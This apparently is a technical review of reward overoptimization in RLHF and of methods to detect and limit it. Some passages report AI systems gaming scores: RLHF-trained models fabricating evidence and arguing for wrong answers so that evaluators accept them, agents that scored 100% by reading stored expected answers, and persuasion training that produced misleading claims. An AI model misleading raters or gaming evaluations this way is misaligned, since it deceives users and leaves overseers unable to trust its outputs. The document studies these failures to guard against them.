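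A model that outscores people must differ from them, so a classifier's accuracy at telling model output from human data is less interesting than what it relies on. The developer can read the examples it classified most confidently and, for a simple classifier, look at the features with the most weight. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a study in which a classifier chose among one human and six model sources and was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Chat-style models used present participial clauses ("smiling at the crowd, she…") two to five times as often as people. GPT-4o used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models had half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives compared with people's own essays.

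The developer has to judge whether each difference the classifier finds between the model's summaries and the human ones is an improvement, a harmless habit or a fault. The gain is probably real if the model's summaries stand out because they contain fewer unsupported facts, but probably not if they stand out because they all end with the same question. The classifier may also pick up something irrelevant, such as a missing space at the end of every human summary.

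Failing to detect a difference between model and human text is weaker evidence than detecting one, especially with a ready-made detector. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested literary excerpts with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from models that were only prompted, but 3% of those from models trained on an author's complete works. A classifier trained on excerpts from the second group might still have distinguished them from human writing.

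### 7. Replace weak references with expert ones

If a model beats carelessly written references but loses to experts, the gain may be real, but the original standard was low. If it also beats experts, the claim that it exceeds human quality is much stronger. Both results depend on who the judges are.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, compete with three language models at writing short excerpts in the style of well-known authors. When the models had only a prompt and examples, expert judges preferred the human excerpts 82.7% of the time. After the models were trained on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI excerpts 62% of the time. Non-experts preferred the AI excerpts in both cases, so a test with only non-expert judges would have rated the prompted models above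 the human writers even before this training.

The two groups also gave different reasons, with non-experts mostly mentioning flow and clarity and experts discussing narrative voice, characters' inner lives and imagery. In the related study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts agreed moderately well about the quality of the prompted excerpts (a kappa of 0.41), but general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08). *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) finds the same split across earlier studies of AI fiction, with ordinary readers often preferring the AI's stories and experts the human ones.

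Expert references can also set the wrong standard. The writers were imitating someone else's style, and the trained models had learned from everything that person had published. The result shows that AI can imitate an author better than skilled writers can, but it doesn't show that AI writes better than the author being imitated.

### Disagreement among reward models

Developers can also look for trouble during training by scoring each output with several reward models, known as an *ensemble*. If one model has a quirk that the others lack, their scores will diverge on outputs that exploit it. Coste and colleagues turned the disagreement into a penalty:

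$$r(y) = \text{average score} - \lambda \times \text{variance of the scores}$$

They got the best results with λ = 0.5. In this invented example, the average alone would choose answer A:

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest score | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, −1.5 | 1.34 | −1.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.9 | 1.09 |

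Both the lowest score and the penalized average rank B above A, because one reward model gives A a very low score. In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n tests with flipped labels, the plain average still led to overoptimization, but these two rules did not. Ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with the flipped ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models on real human preferences and were less optimistic. Reward models built from different pretrained copies chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time, and RLHF increased the disagreement. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n selection with an ensemble of these models won 90% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built from one pretrained copy and 85.3% for a single reward model.

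But the ensemble missed some faults because all its reward models shared them. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After RLHF with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. In a separate experiment that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but that all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

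A developer should therefore investigate when reward models disagree, but should not take their agreement as proof of quality. Developers could have found what the ensemble missed by counting simple features, such as the share of answers with lists.

Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead used one shared network with three small output layers and took the lowest of the three scores. This worked about as well as three full reward models, as measured by a larger gold model. But the three outputs share nearly all of the network, so they are likely to share biases.

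### A worked example

In an invented example, a model's answers score 1.5 standard deviations above the human references on its target metric. The lead shrinks to 0.4 after matching for length. On a held-out metric, the lead is 0.2 of that metric's standard deviation. Experts judging blind prefer the model's answers in 52% of 1,000 pairs, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 55%.

To compare the votes with the scores, suppose quality is normally distributed with the same standard deviation for the model and for people. If the model's true lead is d standard deviations and experts always choose the better answer, the model wins a fraction Φ(d/√2) of the pairs. Real experts make mistakes, so the last column assumes their errors in judging each answer have the same standard deviation as quality.

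| True lead in quality | Wins with perfect judges | Wins with noisy judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 86% | 77% |
| 0.4 | 61% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 54% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The experts' votes rule out a lead near 1.5 in the quality they can see, even if their judgment is quite noisy. A lead of 0.2 is possible with noisy judges, and so is no lead. Length matching removed nearly three-quarters of the lead on the target metric. The developer should describe the model as roughly level with the references and stop using the target metric to measure progress.

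Training may still have worked. If the starting model won only 35% of its comparisons, reaching 52% is a large improvement. The figures also don't show that the extra length was padding. The model could still be slightly better than the references, but the developer would need about 4,900 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true 52% from a tie. The interval assumes that the 1,000 votes are independent, and it would be wider if ten experts with different tastes had each cast 100 of them.

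The 52% figure measures what the experts preferred. If they could not check the answers, they may have voted for some that were convincing but wrong.

### When the raters are misled

Most of these tests rely on people at some point, so a model that has learned to fool people is the hardest case. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied this case with two tasks that have known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

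One reward model for the questions came from evaluations of similar arguments, and another came from general chat preferences. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs:

| Task and reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
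| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The trained models produced more plausible fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the starting model's, so carelessness does not explain the result.

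Checking the metric against human judgments would not have exposed the problem. On the programming task, the training reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. The reward matched the verdicts partly because it failed to detect errors that the evaluators also missed.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later reported serious problems in the code. In the question task, training cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The language model therefore had little chance to learn the right answers, while the reward could still favour persuasive arguments. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut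 off.

When they fixed these problems for the general-reward version and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only that version and did not repeat the human study. With the shortened passages, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so some of the change came from their other adjustments. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often cannot check everything.

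The human results still show that people became worse at spotting these models' errors. But given the critique, these results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when both the model and the scorer have access to the relevant facts. Wen and colleagues' own control also supports this conclusion, since models trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people much less often. The risk is greatest when neither the reward nor the raters can check the answer.

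Newer studies also find that training a model to score higher on one measure can make its answers worse in other ways. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a shopping-assistant test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that training that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) traces this kind of problem to rewarding models for changing people's beliefs without specifying which ways of doing so are acceptable.

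The best protection is to include tasks whose answers the developer can verify independently. If there are no such tasks, the developer can plant known errors and count how many the raters catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters of translations removed most of the planted false error marks, but a minority of raters frequently accepted them.

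With a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate f, the share of outputs that are correct can be estimated from the share that raters approve:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\text{share approved} - (1 - c)}{c - f}$$

If raters had the rates from *EduPanel* and approved 70% of a model's outputs, only about 41% of all its outputs would be correct. If training then made errors harder to spot and the catch rate fell to 34%, approval would rise to 76% even though the model was no more accurate. Developers should therefore measure the catch rate again after training. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than a model's own, in which case even the corrected estimate of how many outputs are correct is too high.

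Reading the model's internal activations has not solved the problem so far. Wen and colleagues tried a method that detects deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance at detecting their RLHF-trained model's errors.

### What the tests cost and when to run them

Length matching needs only existing scores. Scoring fresh human data, training a small classifier and applying an existing held-out metric also take little time or money. Human judgment takes more of both. At three minutes each, 1,000 comparisons take 50 hours, and repeating them at five levels of optimization would take 250 hours. Wen and colleagues used 150 hours for their whole study and paid up to $3 per question and $9 per program. The figures from Chakrabarty and colleagues imply that their expert writers would charge about 27 cents a word, or roughly $120 for a 450-word reference.

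Varying the optimization pressure can also take a lot of computing. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts with a small model. Each of Chandna and colleagues' training runs occupied eight such chips for about three days. Four situations justify the more expensive tests:

- *The model beats real data on a closeness metric.* The developer should first rescore fresh human data and then look for what the metric misses.
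- *Optimization was strong.* This includes choosing from thousands of outputs or revising a prompt many times against the same score, even if nobody changed the model's weights.
- *Training and evaluation share a metric.* Two metrics with different names count as shared if they come from the same preference data or the same underlying model.
- *The score jumps and nobody can explain why.* In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, some AI agents scored 100% on all six sets of tests, where honest runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The agents had found the expected answers in stored files. Reading a few records of what the model did is the quickest way to catch this.

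## Training a model to match the human score instead of exceeding it

Held-out metrics and expert judges can reveal an inflated score after training. A developer can also change the training objective so that a model gains little or nothing by outscoring people.

### Reward Calibration from Demonstration

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to earn the same reward as an example answer to the same prompt. They call the example a demonstration and the method *Reward Calibration from Demonstration*. If r is the ordinary reward, y the model's answer and y_d the demonstration, training maximises

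$$r_{\text{cal}}(x, y) = -\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y_d)\big)^2$$

Suppose a person's answer to some prompt has a reward of 4.0:

| Ordinary reward of the model's answer | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | −4.00 |
| 3.5 | −0.25 |
| 4.0 | 0 |
| 4.5 | −0.25 |
| 6.0 | −4.00 |

If the human score is 4.0, ordinary reinforcement learning would still reward an answer that scores 6.0 more than one that scores 4.0. Calibration penalises the 6.0 answer as heavily as one that scores 2.0, so a model that already scores 4.0 is not rewarded for finding tricks that add two points. A trick can still help a weaker answer, because padding that lifts a poor answer from 3.0 to 4.0 earns the maximum reward.

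Calibration also doesn't quite reproduce the human spread of scores. Suppose human answers to one prompt have scores with mean m and variance v, and the model's have mean m′ and variance v′. The average penalty is

$$(m' - m)^2 + v' + v$$

A model that copied the human writers exactly would have an average penalty of 2v, while a model whose answers all scored m would have an average penalty of v. For any single prompt, the objective therefore favours answers whose scores vary less than those of human answers.

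### Likelihood, film reviews and summaries

Rita and colleagues first used likelihood as the reward. They gave Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, the openings of Wikipedia passages and rewarded it for continuations to which a frozen copy of the model assigned high probability. A larger Llama model then judged whether each text seemed human-written, and the table shows the share that did.

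| Text | Average log-likelihood per token | Accepted as human |
|---|---|---|
| Human continuation | −1.95 | 73% |
| Starting model | −2.28 | 20% |
| Trained to maximise likelihood | −0.19 | 1% |
| Calibrated to human likelihood | −1.94 | 33% |

The likelihood-maximising model far exceeded the human likelihood and repeated itself, as very probable text tends to. Asked to continue an article about the Alexander Briggs House, it wrote that the house's design "was inspired by the Alexander Briggs House" and then repeatedly copied the opening. The calibrated model matched the human likelihood, even in texts much longer than those it had trained on, and wrote varied sentences. But the judge accepted its texts less than half as often as human ones, so matching one score did not make the writing equally good. Nucleus sampling and a slightly lower temperature did as well as the calibrated model without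 extra training.

The second task was to continue positive film reviews from their first ten tokens. The reward came from a classifier that measures how positive a review is.

| Source of reviews | Average reward | Judged positive | Accepted as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.01 | 94% | 73% |
| Imitation training | 1.58 | 77% | 60% |
| Maximum reward, no KL penalty | 2.96 | 94% | 9% |
| Maximum reward, KL weight 0.1 | 2.52 | 94% | 74% |
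| Maximum reward, KL weight 0.3 | 2.01 | 89% | 66% |
| Calibration | 1.97 | 93% | 68% |

Without a KL penalty, the model earned close to the maximum reward, but almost nothing it wrote seemed natural. Calibration avoided this without a search for the right penalty. But the model with a KL weight of 0.1 also outscored the human reviews by a wide margin, and the judge rated its reviews as highly as the human ones on both measures. The writing began to get worse somewhere above a score of 2.52, well beyond the human score.

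The third task was to summarize Reddit posts. The demonstrations were generated summaries that annotators had preferred in pairwise comparisons, so the standard was a selection of good summaries rather than ordinary human writing.

| Summaries | Preference reward | Tokens | Judged factual | Judged verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 91% | 41% |
| Maximum reward, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 100% | 84% |
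| Calibrated reward | 4.17 | 138 | 99% | 87% |
| Maximum reward with tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 | 99% | 44% |
| Calibrated reward and calibrated length | 4.23 | 39 | 99% | 40% |

Calibrating the preference reward alone left the summaries more than three times as long as the demonstrations. Rita and colleagues then also calibrated length, put the two calibrated rewards on a common scale and added them. The summaries then matched the demonstrations on both preference reward and length. Ordinary training needs a weight to balance preference against length, and the researchers had to train models with several weights to find a good one. Calibration needed no weight because the demonstrations already showed the desired balance.

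Unrestrained training did no obvious harm here apart from the extra length. Rita and colleagues suggest this reward model may have been better than the film classifier. They also consider their automatic judge useful mainly for spotting extreme failures, so it may have missed smaller ones.

### The KL penalty

A KL penalty, the usual safeguard in RLHF, limits how far a model moves from its starting point, regardless of the human score. Rita and colleagues found by trial that a penalty weight of 0.3 for film reviews and 0.12 for summaries brought the model close to the demonstrations' average reward. The penalty will not prevent a model from gaming the metric if it can do so while staying close to its starting point, and a strong penalty will rule out good answers that are far from that point.

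*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the fault. The paper adds that some recent large-scale training runs work without one, including a 2025 project that used rule-based rewards to improve reasoning. Rules that check a final answer are harder to exploit than a learned preference score, so this success is only weak evidence that RLHF could do without the penalty.

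The penalty may be useful for some reason other than keeping the model close to the original. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests *reference resets*, which periodically replace the starting model in the penalty with the current one. With full optimization, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the penalty's weight, so i rounds produce the same distribution as one round with weight β/i. In practice, reducing the weight on that schedule worked better than keeping it fixed, but resets worked better still. The paper attributes this to resets holding the model near the region where the previous round had found the reward model reliable.

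### Proxy points

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues stop raising a reward once further increases no longer improve quality. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One was METEOR, a word-overlap score that also counts synonyms, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference reply, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging other measures of wording and variety.

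When they maximised either reward alone, quality rose and then fell, as it had for Gao and colleagues. They call the reward at the peak the *proxy point*. The two rewards are correlated, so raising one changes the best level for the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface showing quality for each combination of rewards and took its highest point. Their most successful method then solves

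$$\min\ \mathrm{KL}(\text{model}\,\|\,\text{start}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average } r_i = \theta_i \text{ for each reward}$$

where θ_i is the proxy point for reward i. Training adjusts the weight on each reward as it goes. The weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls, if necessary below zero, when the reward is above it.

This method gave the best final quality of the five compared, and it held up better than ordinary training when both ran three times as long. Quality leveled off at a lower point when the target was 10% too low, and the model went past the useful range when the target was 10% too high. Using the human score as the target is therefore risky, since the turning point can be well above or below it.

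Finding proxy points requires some measure of true quality, and it took ten training runs. Another version used less compute by searching for them during a single run, but the range of workable targets was small enough that the search may have started near a good one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a learned reward model, using a gold model to measure quality. It repeats the search several times and keeps the most cautious result.

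### Rewards that level off

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, never penalise a high score, but they make each further point worth less. Their reward is

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where y_ref is an answer from the starting model. As in reward-model training, σ turns the difference into an estimated probability that people would prefer the new answer. An answer that ties with the reference earns 0.50. A lead of two points earns 0.88, four points 0.98 and six points 0.998. The first two points therefore add 0.38, while going from four to six adds less than 0.02.

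Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, for one pass through the data. Its length-controlled win rate against the starting model fell to 0.1% with the ordinary reward but was 70.8% with the shaped reward. The ordinary run may have done worse partly because its KL penalty was too weak. The penalty had a weight of 0.005, and in a separate test a weight of 0.1 gave a better win rate than 0.01.

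The shaped reward also prevented collapses in Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons by hand and preferred the trained model's answers in 70% and 71.5% of them, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. But the shaped reward barely improved the best version saved during training. Its main benefit was to keep the model good for longer, so the developer did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

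A developer could instead use human answers as the references. Training would then strongly reward a model for reaching the human score and moderately reward it for exceeding that score, but increases far above it would earn almost no additional reward.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more general limit on optimization called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

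A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If every action does some amount of hidden harm, possibly zero, the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it was originally. That limit is ten times for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%. Best-of-16 selection has a similar guarantee because it makes no output more than 16 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/16 has the same limit, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for best-of-16. Taylor proved that no other strategy under such a limit has a higher average score.

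Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee in terms of performance. If human behavior has an average hidden cost of k, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. Suppose human scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.1:

| Strategy | Average score above human mean | Largest possible expected cost | Guaranteed performance |
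|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate people | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 10 | −7.33 |

The guarantee improves when the model is slightly selective but becomes useless when it is very selective. It also requires a limit on how much the metric can underrate actions, though the metric can overrate them by any amount. Carey shows that only plain imitation has a guarantee if the metric's errors can be arbitrarily large in either direction.

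Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with faulty rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and an agent that maximised this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers imitated only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat the reward-maximising agents in all three environments, but clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, when they imitated the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only environment where the theoretical guarantee applied.

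MIRI also notes that a quantilizer is only as safe as its trusted distribution and performs badly in repeated decisions. If an agent quantilizes ten successive choices at 10% each, a harmful sequence can become ten billion times as likely.

Newer methods for selecting among a model's outputs also avoid always choosing the highest-scoring one. *Soft best-of-n* picks one of n candidates at random, giving higher-scoring candidates better odds. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing n at random and then taking the highest-scoring candidate. This comes very close to the theoretically best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and has one setting to adjust instead of two. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n on models that control robots, with 75 candidates per decision.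 It found only a modest benefit, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of scoring error.

### What matching gives up

Training is often meant to improve on human performance, which a model that only matches people cannot do. If Stiennon and colleagues had trained their summarizer to match the Reddit posters' summaries, its target would have been to win about half the comparisons against them, instead of the roughly 70% it won. Similarly, a Go program trained to match human results would aim to win only half its games against people.

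Calibrating a model to human references can make it worse when the references are poor. Roit and colleagues started with an imitation-trained news summarizer that already scored slightly higher than the references on factual consistency. Calibrating it to the references would have trained it to add more unsupported statements, whereas maximising the score made its summaries much more faithful.

The experiments by Rita and colleagues also support the objection, since two of their models outscored the standard with no visible loss in quality apart from length. Their evidence for calibration is strongest for metrics whose best value lies in the middle, such as likelihood and length. Matching people on those metrics sacrifices little, but on a measure of correctness it means deliberately reproducing the human error rate.

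### Raising the target or narrowing it

One reply is to use better demonstrations. Rita and colleagues suggest filtering a large collection for quality, asking annotators to mark excellent answers, or taking examples from a stronger model. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses the last approach. Its demonstrations are 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1, rather than people, wrote for either adults or children.

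The researchers described each answer by eight features, including length, topics and another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learned to tell demonstrations from the trained model's answers, and the model received more reward the more its answers resembled demonstrations. They kept retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers. The classifier also used the squares of the features, so it could learn that a feature was best at a middle value.

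They compared this with training that simply maximised the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. An automatic judge compared each result with the original 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Win rate from the original model | Win rate after imitation training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0% |
| Maximise the two ratings | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| Match the demonstrations' features | 72.1% | 85.8% |

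After imitation training, maximising the ratings made the model worse, while matching the human score made it better. Matching therefore does not have to hold a model back when the demonstrations are much better than its own output. But this argument requires such demonstrations, and it does not help a developer who wants results better than any of them.

Another option is to let the model outscore people up to a limit. If h is the human score and m a margin, the reward could be

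$$r_{\text{capped}} = \min(r,\ h + m)$$

With h = 4 and m = 1, answers scoring 5 and 6 earn the same reward, but an answer scoring 4.5 still earns more than one scoring 4. The developer could set the margin at the highest level where the metric still matches people's judgments in fresh comparisons, and raise it after improving the reward model.

Evidence for such caps is mixed. Fu and colleagues found that a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced overoptimization and that a lower ceiling helped more, though they did not base the ceiling on human scores. They also tested a reward that levels off around the 85th percentile of the reference scores, but the model still got worse, and its final win rate was 47.6%. In experiments by Moskovitz and colleagues, a method that maximised both rewards, capped at the proxy points, did worse than one that aimed for those points exactly, which they attribute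 to unstable training.

A developer can also restrict only style and let correctness rise. Rita and colleagues came close to this when they maximised the preference reward with a tuned length penalty. The resulting summaries outscored the demonstrations on preference and were only ten tokens longer.

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, a paper from Meta, offer a way to match the whole spread of a feature instead of its average. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a program sorts them into categories. In the simplest version, each answer earns

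$$\alpha \times \text{correctness} + (1 - \alpha)\times(\text{target share} - \text{actual share})$$

where the shares are those of the answer's own category. Suppose the categories are "long" and "short", people write half their answers in each, and 12 of the model's 16 answers are long. Long answers lose 0.25 on the second term and short ones gain 0.25. With α = 0.8, a correct short answer earns 0.85, a correct long one 0.75 and a wrong short one 0.05. The model is pushed towards the human mix of lengths, but being right still matters far more.

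Kulkarni and colleagues tested the method on the language of the answers, not their length. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model that used five languages about equally. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model came to answer mostly in Chinese on one set of maths problems and mostly in Spanish on another, although nobody had asked for either. Their method moved the mix towards the chosen target but lost some accuracy. A developer would have to check whether limits on length or agreement also reduce accuracy.

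Most of this evidence comes from small models. Rita and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, Fu and colleagues used models with up to 9 billion, and the two 2026 studies of matching used models with 3 to 4 billion. Larger models may find subtler ways to exploit a reward, but they may also be trained with better reward models, which would make a strict human target less necessary.
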